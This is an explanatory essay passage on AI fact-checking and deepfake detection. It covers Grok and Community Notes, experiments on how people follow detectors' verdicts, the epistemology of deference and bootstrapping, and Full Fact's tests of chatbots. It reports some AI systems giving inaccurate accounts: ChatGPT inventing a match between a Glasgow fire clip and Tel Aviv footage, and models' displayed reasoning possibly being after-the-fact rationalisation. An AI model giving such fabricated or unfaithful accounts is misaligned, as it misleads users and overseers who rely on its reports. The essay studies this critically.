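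Bobek and colleagues conclude instead that Grok and the volunteers' notes run in parallel and complement each other. They studied 69,157 posts that people had asked Grok about. Posts that drew more questions were no more or less likely to receive a helpful note, once the researchers had allowed for popularity and other features. But a comparison between posts would not detect volunteers who had left the programme, since their absence would affect every post. Zhou and Hou's projection can detect such a loss, but it cannot separate Grok's effect from that of anything else that changed that spring. Grok probably drew some people away, though how many is uncertain.

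Notes are much less common than Grok's answers, and they appear later. Wack and Warren looked at 29,294 posts that people had asked Grok about. Volunteers had written a note on 15.6% of them, and X displayed one on 3.3%. The median displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok.

A displayed note is still informative. Posts that Grok judged false had one 7.0% of the time, compared with 1.6% for posts it judged true. If Grok's verdicts are roughly right, a note raises the chance that a post is false from 50% to about 81%. The absence of a note lowers that chance only to about 49%, so readers learn almost nothing from it, much as they learn little from a missing watermark. Of the notes on posts that Grok judged true, 37.4% did not contradict its verdict but objected to the framing, missing context or a side detail.

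Readers cannot use Community Notes to confirm that a doubted post is accurate. Volunteers may classify a post as "not misleading", and they wrote 2,981 such notes on the posts in the sample, but under X's rules none of them are displayed. Professional fact-checkers rarely publish confirmations either. In a collection of about 118,000 of their verdicts, only 8% were "true". When someone wrongly suspects that a real photograph is fake, an AI assistant may be the only service that will confirm that it is real, which helps to explain why people ask Grok despite its record.

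Since September 2025, X has also let AI systems write notes. Human Progress' *LLMs Show Promising Capabilities for Fact Checking on Social Media* describes one that processes a post's text, pictures and video, searches the web and X, and then drafts a note. Human volunteers rate these notes like any other. According to Indicator, AI systems wrote about 11% of the notes rated "helpful" in December 2025 and about 18% in the first weeks of January 2026.

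The volunteers therefore found many AI-written notes good enough to display. The rising share does not show that AI notes are better than human ones, because the share would also rise if the AI systems submitted more notes or human volunteers wrote fewer. A "helpful" rating also does not establish that a note is accurate.

Still, a reader has better reason to believe an AI-written note on display than a reply from Grok, even if similar models wrote both, because people who usually disagree have read and approved the note, while nobody had to approve the reply. That approval is better evidence if the volunteers opened the note's sources before rating it, since they might have caught a mistake. If they instead asked Grok whether the note was right, they may only be passing on the opinion of another language model.

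## Experiments on following a machine's verdict

A correct verdict helps only the people who believe it, and a wrong one harms mostly them. Ideally, users would follow a machine only when it is right, but anyone who could always tell would not need the machine. Users therefore have to decide how far to rely on it from what they know of its record and their own ability. Researchers have tested how well people do this by asking them to judge an item with and without a machine's verdict.

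### How well people spot fakes unaided

Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 in which people tried to tell AI-made text, images or voices from human ones. Accuracy ranged from 28% to 100% but was mostly close to the 50% expected from guessing. People were reliably better than chance in all three results on voices, three of seven on images and only two of 24 on text. The review probably somewhat understates people's ability, because Ramos based the margins of error on the number of people in each study rather than the number of judgements. As a result, two raters who recognised AI-written application statements with 97% and 99% accuracy did not count as better than chance.

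How well people spot fakes depends heavily on which program made them. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) showed 136 laypeople photographs typical of small civil disputes, such as a dented car or spoiled food. Participants were right 64.8% of the time overall, but only 48.5% and 51.0% on pictures from the two strongest image generators. In *Fooling the Mind Twice*, Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) tested 110 participants on two older collections of deepfake videos. Participants scored 63.3% and 59.5% at first viewing. The DF26 volunteers missed almost half of the fakes from the newest video generators.

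As of late 2026, ordinary people are probably right 60–65% of the time on older or weaker fakes and close to guessing on the best new ones. They also overrate themselves. In Hashmi and colleagues' study, participants' confidence was about 12 points higher than their accuracy, which would lead them to give too little weight to a good machine's verdict.

### Deepfake videos with a model's prediction

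Groh, Epstein and colleagues (2021) reported the best-known experiment on following a detector in *Deepfake Detection by Human Crowds, Machines, and Machine-informed Crowds*, published in the journal PNAS in January 2022. They recruited 304 people, and another 9,188 found the experiment's website on their own. Participants watched videos from a set of 50 short clips of unknown actors, and knew that half were fakes. After each video they moved a slider to show how confident they were that it was fake or real. They then saw the probability a detection model had assigned to the video, and could move the slider again.

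The model had beaten 2,115 others in an international contest. It correctly classified 80% of these 50 videos, but only 65% of the contest's full test set. Seeing its predictions raised the recruited participants' accuracy from 66% to 73%. They moved the slider in 24% of trials and switched to the opposite answer in 12%.

- On the 40 videos that the model classified correctly, participants became 10.4% more accurate on average.
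- On the 10 where it was wrong or undecided, they became 2.7% less accurate. The worst case was a blurry fake that the model rated only 28% likely to be one, after which accuracy fell by 18%.

The model was right more often than participants were, even when they had its help, so they would have done better to copy it. But copying would have failed on two extra fakes, of Kim Jong-un and Vladimir Putin, which the model gave a 2% and an 8% chance of being fake. Many participants who had recognised these videos as fake changed their minds after seeing the model's estimates. The share who recognised the Kim video fell from 56% to 34%, and the share who recognised the Putin video fell from 70% to 55%. Groh and colleagues suspect that the model failed because it was trained on swapped faces, whereas these videos altered the lips. Viewers could also ask whether Putin would say such a thing in English,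 which the model could not do.

### Headlines with ChatGPT's fact checks

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues tested written verdicts in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023, published in PNAS in 2024). They showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and others said whether they would share it. Within each group, some saw only the headlines, some also saw a fact check by ChatGPT, some could click to reveal that fact check, and some saw a fact check written by a person.

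ChatGPT's verdicts were lopsided:

| | Judged true | Unsure | Judged false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 true headlines | 3 | 13 | 4 |
| 20 false headlines | 0 | 2 | 18 |

DeVerna and colleagues measured discernment, the share of true headlines that people believed minus the share of false ones they believed. ChatGPT's fact checks lowered discernment by 4.5 points, a change small enough to be due to chance, while the human fact checks raised it by 18 points.

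When ChatGPT wrongly labelled true headlines false, belief in them fell by about 13 points. When it gave an uncertain verdict on false headlines, belief in them rose by about 9 points. Its 18 correct "false" verdicts did not significantly reduce belief in those headlines. The one clear benefit was that people became 11 points more willing to share the true headlines it had labelled correctly.

Readers' response to "unsure" was less irrational than the harm suggests. ChatGPT was unsure about 13 true headlines and only two false ones, so a reader who took "unsure" as a mild sign of truth in this set would usually have been right. The true headlines were more recent and may not have been in the model's training data. The 9-point rise was also measured on just two headlines.

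The comparison with human fact checks was not a fair test of AI as a source, because each human fact check opened with a clear, correct verdict, while ChatGPT gave one for only 21 of the 40 headlines. The experiment does not show that people dismiss a fact check because AI wrote it. In the later survey experiment on X, AI fact checks did improve people's beliefs.

### When people change their minds

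Both machines in these experiments are now obsolete. The detector dates from 2020, and the version of ChatGPT could not search the web. The findings about people have held up better. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined Groh and colleagues' deepfake data with nine other datasets, on subjects from news headlines to skin cancer. The combined data contained more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. The machines were right 77% of the time.

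People and the machine disagreed in about a third of cases. In those cases, people adopted the machine's answer 34% of the time when it was right, and kept their own answer 80% of the time when the machine was wrong. They could tell good advice from bad only slightly, and they mostly kept their original answers. In 100 typical cases, the machine would contradict the person correctly in 21 and wrongly in 13. At these rates, people would be right in about 17 or 18 of those 34 cases, whereas always accepting the machine's answer would make them right in 21.

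Berger and colleagues compared this with a procedure in which a person and a machine judge the item separately and, if they disagree, a second person decides without seeing the machine's advice. This procedure was more accurate in all ten datasets, by about 4.5 points overall. When the machine was correct, the second person agreed with it 71% of the time, since they had no earlier answer to defend. They were worse at rejecting its mistakes, but those were less common.

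People sometimes accept a machine's verdict over their own. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) had a chatbot argue with people who had misjudged whether a news picture and headline were real. Participants changed their answer in 81% of these conversations. But the researchers had removed the six items that the chatbot misclassified, so it always argued for the correct answer. The study therefore can't show how many people the chatbot would have talked out of a correct answer.

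One bad experience can also end a person's reliance on a tool. In *Fact-Check Your Information*, a 2026 study of how people check data-driven articles, one participant stopped using an automatic checker for the rest of the session after a single wrong verdict. The inference was hasty, but stopping may not have been a bad decision, since the tool recognised only 12 of 29 misleading claims, while participants recognised 15.

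### Replacing or weighing one's own reasons

Philosophers disagree about what a sensible person should do with an authority's verdict. Linda Zagzebski defends the pre-emption thesis, which holds that the verdict should replace the person's own reasons for or against the claim rather than be weighed alongside them. On this view, a patient who accepts a cardiologist's diagnosis should not then adjust it even slightly towards their own hunch.

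The main support for deferring to a machine's verdict is the track-record argument, which Lange (2025) explains in *Epistemic Deference to AI*. If a source is right more often than you are, you will be right most often by adopting its verdicts. When you overrule it for your own reasons, you replace a more reliable judgement with a less reliable one. This fits Groh and colleagues' main result, that participants who combined the model's prediction with their own impression were right less often than the model.

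Lange sets out three objections and argues that AI makes each of them worse.

- An authority may not have considered something the layperson knows. Users may assume that an AI with an impressive record has already taken it into account.
- People can grow up trusting a corrupt authority, and if they set aside their own reasons they lose the means of finding out. AI systems can also shape what their users see, and their errors show less plainly than a person's hesitation or inconsistency.
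- Someone who drops their own reasons may understand less than before. A human expert can usually supply better reasons in exchange, but an opaque system may supply only a result.

The Putin video illustrates the first objection. The second shows how pre-emption could turn into blind trust, since a user who no longer consults her own evidence may not notice when the source is wrong. Loss of understanding matters a lot to a doctor but less to someone who only wants to know whether a picture is real.

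Lange's alternative is that an AI's verdict should count as one reason among others. By default the user still defers to a system with a proven advantage, but withholds or reconsiders deference on any of four grounds:

- **Domain mismatch:** the question lies outside the area in which the system has proved reliable.
- **Signs of unreliability:** there is evidence of systematic bias or repeated errors.
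- **Conflicting authority:** a comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- **New evidence:** the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

The two views are closer than they sound. Zagzebski's thesis applies only to a source that the user has good reason to think more reliable than herself. Domain mismatch and repeated errors undermine that reason, so her followers could withhold deference on those grounds too. The two sides disagree about new evidence on the claim itself. If a video supposedly shows an explosion in a square, but the user was there at the time and saw none, it would be absurd for her to ignore this because a detector passed the video, so Lange is right about such cases. But people who overrate their ability to judge by eye will think they have new evidence far more often than they do, which is the danger behind the track-record argument.

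### An example at even odds

Suppose a video is equally likely to be fake or real. A user is right 60% of the time, a machine is right 85% of the time, and their errors are independent. Each judgement multiplies the odds in its own favour, the user's by 0.60 ÷ 0.40 = 1.5 and the machine's by 0.85 ÷ 0.15 = 5.67.

- If they agree, the odds that they are right are 1.5 × 5.67 = 8.5 to 1, or about 90%.
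- If they disagree, the odds that the machine is right are 5.67 ÷ 1.5 = 3.8 to 1, or about 79%.

The user should follow the machine whether or not it agrees with her, as Zagzebski would advise. But if she discards her own judgement, she will be 85% confident in both cases, which is too low when she and the machine agree and too high when they disagree. Weighing her judgement with the machine's changes how confident she should be, but not which answer she accepts. It would change the answer if her evidence were unusually strong, say good enough to make her right 95% of the time.

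Prior odds matter too. If only one in ten of the videos she checks is fake, a video this machine calls "fake" has a 39% chance of being fake, before she looks at it herself. This does not refute the track-record argument, because someone who called every such video real would be right 90% of the time, so the machine has no advantage on this material over a user who knows the base rate.

Independent errors are a more plausible assumption for a person and a chatbot than for two chatbots. Tan and colleagues found that people's errors were largely uncorrelated with those of four AI models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, while the models' errors correlated strongly with one another.

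In the same study, the models' "AI-made" verdicts were much more reliable than their "real" verdicts. The four models never called a genuine photograph AI-made, but on average they caught only 5.9% of the pictures from the generator that was hardest to detect. If a picture is equally likely to be a genuine photograph or to come from that generator, a user should accept an "AI-made" verdict almost without question, but a "real" verdict should raise her confidence that the picture is genuine only from 50% to about 52%.

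### Outside the validated range

Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian (2026), in *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos*, compared 95 detectors with 200 people. The detectors averaged 61% accuracy on a standard collection of deepfakes, and people averaged 74%. The researchers also asked volunteers to film themselves at home with their own devices, and swapped the faces in copies of the videos. The detectors' accuracy fell to 54% on this second set, little better than guessing, while people reached 78%. The detectors had trained on other collections, and the home videos had more varied lighting and camera angles.

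Suppose the machine's accuracy in the example also drops to 54%, while the user's stays at 60%. When they disagree, the user is more likely to be right, with a 56% chance against the machine's 44%. If she does not know that the video is outside the machine's validated range, she will still follow the machine and be 79% confident in its verdict.

The table compares four ways of using the machine. It assumes that people accept and reject advice at the average rates Berger and colleagues found, and that a second user is also right 60% of the time.

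| Method | Right if the machine is 85% accurate | Right if the machine is 54% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| User ignores the machine | 60% | 60% |
| User sees the verdict and may revise | 70% | 62% |
| Second user settles disagreements | 77% | 62% |
| User always follows the machine | 85% | 54% |

People's reluctance to follow the machine's verdict loses them 15 points when the machine is good but protects them when it is bad. Always following it is the best method in the first case and the worst in the second. Knowing which case applies is therefore more useful than any general attitude towards AI, and only tests on similar material can show which one does.

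### Explanations, warmth and displayed reasoning

Explanations often only make a machine more convincing, though they could in principle help users catch its errors. *Show me the evidence* (2026) summarises earlier research in which some kinds of explanation made people more likely to accept wrong advice. Four of the datasets Berger and colleagues used included advice with explanations. Dermatologists who saw the AI's explanations were no more accurate than those who saw only its verdicts.

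Many assistants now also display what looks like step-by-step reasoning before they answer. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, argue that this encourages people to treat a system as an authority. The displayed steps can improve the final answer, but they do not always match how the model reached it, and users often see only a summary. A reader who finds the steps sensible may therefore have learned little about why the model called a photograph fake. Lack and colleagues cite research in which even random explanations raised trust. Their paper is an argument, not an experiment, and they do not claim that displayed reasoning always makes people defer. Their advice that assistants should stop giving users reasons seems too sweeping, because users can check some reasons, such as "this picture appeared in a 2019 news report".

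Friendliness can have a similar effect. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people searched for information with chatbots and could use fact-checking tools. They agreed more often with a warm chatbot specifically when it was wrong, even though 87% of them used at least one of the tools. Some checked the chatbot's answer by asking the same chatbot again.

### Interface changes that help

Designers often suggest that people should commit to an answer before they see the machine's. Earlier research supports this, but Groh and colleagues' participants did so and the model's answer still led many of them to abandon a correct answer about Putin. Berger and colleagues' procedure goes further by counting the first answer and not letting the person revise it. It requires a second person for between 22% and 49% of items, depending on the dataset. A newsroom can arrange this more easily than someone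 alone with a phone, though that person can still ask a friend what they think of a video before mentioning the detector's score.

Larger groups do better still. When Postiglione and colleagues pooled many people's separate ratings, accuracy on the home videos rose from 78% to 93%. Adding the detectors' ratings made no real difference to accuracy on those videos, but raised it from 89% to 94% on the standard collection. It also removed the few high-confidence errors that remained in the pooled ratings for both collections.

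According to research reviewed in *Show me the evidence*, links to evidence can reduce overreliance, but few people open them. Statements of uncertainty have also helped people recognise unreliable advice. DeVerna and colleagues' result suggests that the wording matters, since readers took a bare "unsure" as a reason to believe false headlines. A message saying that the tool has never been tested on compressed video, and that its result should not count as evidence either way, would be less likely to mislead them.

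### Losing the ability to check

Every reason not to defer to a machine depends on the user still being able to notice that something is wrong. Lange worries that experts who always defer will lose this ability. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) extends the worry to ordinary users who let a chatbot form their beliefs for them, but it is a conceptual analysis with no new data.

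Rani and colleagues have the most direct evidence. In each of three sessions over four weeks, their 67 participants judged news items alone, discussed them with a chatbot, and then judged new items alone. Discussion with the chatbot raised accuracy by about 21 points. But accuracy on the new items fell 15.3 points from the first session to the last, nearly all of it because participants failed to recognise fakes.

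This is weaker evidence of lasting damage than it appears. Accuracy at the start of each session, before anyone had used the chatbot, fell by only 6.8 points over the four weeks, which could be chance. Participants may have been tired or disengaged after a long conversation. Everyone used the chatbot, so there was no comparison group that practiced unaided for four weeks. The results are still evidence against the idea that people learn to spot fakes by watching an AI do it.

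Ordinary practice may not teach people much either. Hashmi and colleagues told participants the right answer after every video and then showed them the same videos again. Accuracy rose by only 5 percentage points on one collection and 9 on the other, to about 68% on both, although anyone who remembered all the answers would have scored 100%. In Rani and colleagues' study, people whose chatbot asked guiding questions tended to be better at spotting fakes unaided, and those whose chatbot gave the answer at the start tended to be worse. These are correlations from a small sample, and the chatbot may have adapted its approach to the person. A trial that randomly assigned people to a questioning or an answering chatbot could show whether the questions help.

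## Chatbots before and after a human fact check

Someone who can't judge a picture by eye can look for a journalist who has investigated it, and an assistant with web search can do the same. In February 2026, Full Fact began recording how much difference a published fact check makes to chatbots' answers. Shortly before publishing a fact check, its reporters wrote a neutral question that a reader might ask about the claim and put it to three Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT. They asked again after publication.

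In the first five months they found 39 major errors, 33 from before publication and six from after. Each error is one entry in a list and can cover several models, so counting each model's answer separately gives 67 wrong answers.

| Model | Wrong before the fact check | Wrong after it |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 23 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 1 |
| ChatGPT | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 | 2 |

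Some answers improved because the assistant found the fact check. Grok's first answer described an AI image of a Jewish charity's burning ambulances as a real scene from an arson attack in London. After Full Fact published its fact check, Grok's answer cited it and no longer treated the image as real. Gemini 2.5 Flash's first answer stated that the commentator Katie Hopkins had confronted Muslim MPs in the House of Commons, and its later answer corrected this and cited the fact check.

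Other answers were still wrong after the fact checks. Two Gemini models still accepted as real an AI image of Earth, supposedly from the Artemis II moon mission, although Grok and another Gemini model had found the fact check and changed their answers. Grok still described a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant as real. It also withdrew a false quotation it had attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then said that he was not the mayor.

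Full Fact's published account gives the number of errors but not the error rate, because it does not state how many questions the reporters asked. If they asked all five models about 100 claims, 60 wrong answers before publication would be an error rate of 12%, but if they asked about 40, it would be 30%. Even a known rate would apply only to the claims fact-checkers choose, which are mostly false and often difficult. Only one of the 33 early entries involves calling real footage AI-generated, the mistake people made about Minab.

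Six of the 60 early wrong answers appear again in the later list. If the reporters repeated every question, most answers improved, but the fact checks may not have caused all the improvement. Other outlets may have published corrections in the meantime, and assistants sometimes change their answers for no visible reason. Asking each question twice before publication would have shown how much the answers varied without the fact checks.

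### The companies' objections

OpenAI objected that Full Fact had tested the API rather than the ChatGPT that most people use. That is a good reason not to quote the results as an error rate for the app, but it doesn't show that the trial made the models look worse than they are, since Renault and colleagues found that Grok agreed with fact-checkers more often through its API than on X.

OpenAI also said that the prompts contained links to social media posts, not the image or video files themselves. A model that cannot open a link has little but the question to work from, which may explain some of the stranger answers, such as ChatGPT's description of an AI-made political rally in Wigan as a car boot sale. But people often have only a link, and an answer should make clear when the model had no access to the video. When reporters asked about a clip of a fire near Glasgow Central Station, ChatGPT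 named a street in Tel Aviv and replied that the clip matched footage an Israeli outlet had posted on 26 October 2024, a match it must have made up if it had no access to the clip.

Google called the models out of date and the API unrepresentative, and said the claims "were consistently debunked" when it retested them on the Gemini website. The two older models did give 21 of Gemini's 28 early wrong answers, but the other seven came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, then part of Google's newest generation. The retest is weak evidence about how Gemini handles new claims. Google ran it after Full Fact had got in touch, when the fact checks were already online, so Gemini may have been repeating them. X did not respond.

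### Copying a verdict and reaching one

An assistant can only cite a fact check that somebody has written. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how much assistants depend on existing fact checks. In its test, 15 models predicted PolitiFact's ratings poorly until they received selected evidence.

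They scored each model with the macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1. For one label, such as "Half true", precision P is the share of the model's uses of the label that were correct, and recall R is the share of the claims with that label that the model found. The two combine as

F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

and the macro F1 is the average over PolitiFact's six labels. Ordinary models that relied on their training alone scored between about 0.1 and 0.3. Models that reason before answering did little better, and one did worse. Web search raised the scores of two OpenAI models by 0.35 and 0.50, but Google's models scored lower with search than without it and hardly ever cited a source.

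The largest gains came from giving the models summaries of PolitiFact's articles. For each claim, a program retrieved the three, six or nine closest summaries from a database of 24,451. The best score with these summaries was 0.90. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that the models' main limitation is access to the right information rather than how they reason about it.

Their experiment supports only part of this conclusion. Every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the program put the right summary among the top six 98% of the time, so a model could score well by finding the matching summary and copying its last line. To test whether the models can weigh evidence, the researchers would have to give them the same summaries without the verdicts. Copying may also explain much of the gain from web search, since OpenAI's search models linked to PolitiFact's article on the claim in 44–46%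 of their answers.

A curated database is still a good way to deal with old falsehoods that return. In Full Fact's trial, Grok said that a 2022 video of a fire in Saudi Arabia showed Tel Aviv under Iranian attack. A stored fact check of that video might have prevented the mistake, but the database would have no fact check for a new video. DeVerna and colleagues did not test breaking news, where they expect models may do worse.

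If assistants are right largely because people have checked claims, they may become less reliable as people come to check mainly with assistants. As an invented example, suppose an assistant is right about 90% of the claims that a person has already checked and 60% of the others. If human checks cover 40% of what users ask about, the assistant is right 72% of the time. If coverage falls to 10%, accuracy drops to 63%, even though the model has not changed. There are signs of this trend. For example, Community Notes fell after Grok joined X, and Grok may have partly caused the fall. Fact-checking organisations still pay for an investigation when readers get its result from an assistant and never visit their sites.

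Users might not notice the drop in accuracy, especially if they judge the assistant by its own answers.

### A perfect record for any detector

Suppose a man installs a detector and, each time it gives a verdict, believes it and records that it was correct. After 100 videos, its record is 100 out of 100. It would have the same record if it had flipped a coin each time, so the likelihood ratio is 1, and he should be no more confident in it than on the first day.

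Jonathan Vogel used a similar case in 2000 to attack reliabilism, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* explains. Roxanne's car has a highly reliable fuel gauge, but she does not know that it is reliable. When the gauge reads "F", she believes both that it reads "F" and that the tank is full. From these beliefs she concludes that the gauge is right on this occasion. After doing this many times, she infers that the gauge is reliable. Her eyesight, the gauge and her use of induction are all reliable, so reliabilists seem forced to accept that she now knows the gauge is reliable. Vogel thinks she obviously doesn't, and he calls the procedure bootstrapping. *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity* points out that she never checked the fuel level independently of the gauge, such as with a dipstick in the tank.

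Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the problem extends well beyond reliabilism. Any theory on which people can gain knowledge from a source before they know it is reliable also allows them to use that knowledge to vouch for the source. Cohen calls the result easy knowledge. Requiring people to establish a source's reliability first, by some other means, would prevent this, but they would then need to establish the reliability of those means, and so on. Since nobody has an endless supply of sources, this requirement seems to imply that nobody knows anything.

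William Alston accepted that some circularity is unavoidable for what he called basic sources, such as perception, memory and reasoning. To show that eyesight is reliable, someone would have to check that things people have seen were really there, which means looking at them. Alston thought that people can still be justified in trusting their eyes, provided that eyesight is in fact reliable. He admitted that this answer was disappointing, because a believer in crystal balls could defend them in the same way. At one time he also argued, on practical grounds, that nobody can investigate anything without some established way of forming beliefs, and that people could hardly give up perception if they tried. Philosophers have not settled the matter. *Epistemic Circularity* ends by calling the problem a genuine paradox, while *Easy Knowledge Revisited* (2025) takes the opposing view seriously,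 asking why a legitimate method should not be able to certify itself.

Testing a detector does not require settling this dispute, because a detector is not a basic source. A tester can film her own kitchen, make a video of a second kitchen with a video generator, and give both clips to the detector. She relies on her eyes and memory, rather than the detector, to know which clip is real. She may be unable to defend them without circularity, but she relies on them for everything else too. Alston excuses perception from such a check because there is nothing more basic to check it against, and that excuse does not apply to someone who never tests a detector.

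One diagnosis of bootstrapping is that the resulting belief is not sensitive, meaning that the person would hold it even if it were false. Roxanne would believe her gauge was reliable even if it were faulty, because a faulty gauge would have given her the same run of apparent successes. This is close to the definition of blind trust, since the man with the detector would also go on trusting it if it failed. Critics reply that sensitivity is too strict as a general condition on knowledge, because some ordinary inductive knowledge does not meet it. Another diagnosis is that circular reasoning cannot remove a defeater. Once someone has learned that an assistant makes mistakes about war footage, its answers on that subject are in doubt, so no number of them can restore the lost trust.

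Many people use one AI to check another. Suppose a detector is right 80% of the time, and its user marks its answer correct whenever an assistant, also right 80% of the time, agrees.

| How the assistant's errors relate to the detector's | Accuracy that the user records |
|---|---|
| Independent | 68% |
| Agrees with 90% of the right verdicts and 60% of the wrong ones | 84% |
| Agrees with every verdict | 100% |

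The recorded accuracy rises as the two systems become more alike, while the real accuracy stays at 80% throughout.

### How scientists calibrated thermometers

Much disputed footage has no known answer to test against, and early thermometer makers had the same problem. They needed a rule for converting a liquid's expansion into temperature, but testing the rule seemed to require already knowing the temperature. The philosopher Hasok Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement ("nomic" means relating to laws) in a 2004 book on the history of thermometers. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, lecture notes on the book, gives readings from thermometers that agree at 0 and 100 °C. When the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one 26.

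Even 100 °C took work to establish. Granados Mateo recounts in *How scientists made temperature measurable* that the best eighteenth-century thermometers differed by several degrees Fahrenheit on the boiling point of water. The Genevan scientist Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking the air out of a flask of water, which then reached 112.2 °C before boiling explosively. Scientists eventually used the steam above boiling water, at a standard pressure, as their reference because its temperature was steadier.

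De Luc also tried to find the best liquid for thermometers. He mixed hot and cold water in known proportions, calculated the expected temperature, and saw which thermometer came closest. When the calculated temperature was 40 degrees, mercury showed 38.6, alcohol 33.7 and water 19.2. But his argument for mercury depended on the assumption that each extra degree takes the same amount of heat, which John Dalton denied.

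In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault asked a more modest question that he could answer without a theory. He reasoned that if a type of thermometer gives true temperatures, all thermometers of that type must at least agree with each other. He varied the glass in mercury thermometers and the density of the air in air thermometers. When an air thermometer showed 350 °C, a mercury thermometer made with one kind of glass showed 354 and one made with another showed 360.5. The air thermometers stayed within about 0.3 degrees of each other. He still used mercury thermometers inside his air apparatus to correct for a small amount of air in its thin tubes. Their errors made little difference there.

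Regnault had not proved that air thermometers were right, since they could all have been wrong in the same way. Agreement between different types of thermometer is better evidence. Claude Pouillet measured the freezing point of mercury with an air thermometer, alcohol thermometers, and a thermocouple, which uses the voltage between two metals. All of them gave about −40 °C. Each had different weaknesses, so they were unlikely to all be wrong by the same amount. In the longer process, which Chang calls epistemic iteration, scientists start from an inherited standard, use it to build a better one, and then use the better one to correct the first.

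Modern measurement theory includes both demands. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, some philosophers hold that results should fit background theory and agree across different instruments and environments, so that people can attribute them to the object rather than the instrument.

Comparing methods can even yield error rates. Suppose methods A, B and C each judge the same disputed videos. Each is better than chance, makes mistakes equally often on real and fake videos, and errs independently of the others. Let *a* be A's accuracy, and let AB be the share of videos on which A and B agree, with AC and BC defined in the same way. Then

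(2*a* − 1)² = (2AB − 1) × (2AC − 1) ÷ (2BC − 1)

If A and B agree on 74% of the videos, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%, the right-hand side is 0.48 × 0.32 ÷ 0.24 = 0.64, which means A is right 90% of the time. The same method gives 80% for B and 70% for C, without anyone having to know which videos were fake. But comparing methods works only if some of them fail for different reasons. If A and B are AI products that share errors and therefore agree on 84% of the videos, the estimates rise to 98% for A and 86% for B, and fall to 67% for C, the only independent method.

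### Fixed points for pictures

Testers can use known originals to calibrate detectors, much as ice and steam were used to calibrate thermometers. Like the boiling point of water, the originals are a good standard only under stated conditions. To learn how a detector handles clips from a messaging app, for example, a tester has to send the originals through that app first.

When nobody has the original of a disputed clip, investigators can compare methods, as Pouillet did. Witnesses can describe what happened, though they may lie or misremember. A site visit can confirm the place and the damage, but often not the date. Some cameras sign files with Content Credentials as they record, but they would also sign footage of a fake playing on a screen. A flaw in a detector would not cause any of these failures.

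The methods can also correct each other. A site visit may show that a witness named the wrong street. Once investigators have settled enough cases, developers can retrain a detector on them, and the new version may flag a clip that journalists had labelled genuine. If the journalists check with the photographer and find that the label was wrong, the detector has improved the standard it was built on. But changing the label merely because the detector flagged the clip would repeat Roxanne's mistake.

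The comparison is limited because people who make fakes, unlike mercury, change their behaviour to deceive. A detector therefore needs new tests whenever the fakes change, while Regnault's results still hold for the same glass and air.

### Fabricated articles as evidence

Human work can also mislead an assistant. Full Fact asked the models whether Prince William had challenged Sadiq Khan, the mayor of London, over the city's priorities. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly replied that there were no such reports. But it falsely added that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs and expressed concerns about Khan's policies, and it linked to fake news articles of a kind that Full Fact often debunks. A reader who opened the links would still have had to see that the articles were unreliable to catch the mistake.

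In the PolitiFact test, the search models chose better sources. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center reports that NewsGuard rated nearly 99% of those sources generally credible. But PolitiFact had already investigated all of the claims, so good sources were easy to find. A newly invented hoax may be the only thing online about its subject.

In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind and Google Research expect the problem to grow as AI agents publish more of what other agents read. In one of their scenarios, an agent writing a report on market sentiment picks up a fictional story about a company's collapse and reports it as news, and other AI systems then repeat it. Agents could also produce pages that look like the work of several independent sources, so someone who counted the pages would mistake a single invented claim for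 a consensus.

One proposed remedy is falsifiability, which means an agent should give its conclusions in a form that others can prove wrong. It should record which tools it used, how it vetted its sources, how much weight it gave to conflicting evidence, and what would change its conclusion. For example, an assistant that said a photograph was taken in Minab could add that an earlier copy of the picture would refute this, so the reader would know what to search for.

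A falsifiable answer helps only if someone tests it. ChatGPT's claim about the Glasgow fire was easy to test because it named an outlet, a date and a street, but most people would probably have taken that detail as a sign of accuracy. The record of how the agent reached its answer also has to be true. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that models' current explanations may be after-the-fact rationalisations. Their proposal for standard logs of queries between agents seems more promising, as long as ordinary software keeps the logs and the model cannot rewrite them. Such a log would have shown whether Gemini had really sent a file to SynthID.

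They also suggest "knowledge sanctuaries", protected collections of human-vetted scientific, historical and cultural knowledge that libraries, universities and heritage organisations would maintain. An assistant could compare a supposed photograph from Artemis II with the mission's own archive. These collections would help less in the first hours after an air strike, when nobody has had time to vet anything, but they could still help indirectly by supplying known originals for testing the tools people use then. Whoever chooses the material would have to vet it without those tools, or the tests would be circular.

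Marchal and colleagues suggest that when two agents disagree, a third might examine their logs and decide between them. This could catch a misreported source but would do little about an error that all three share.

### Who answers for an opaque system

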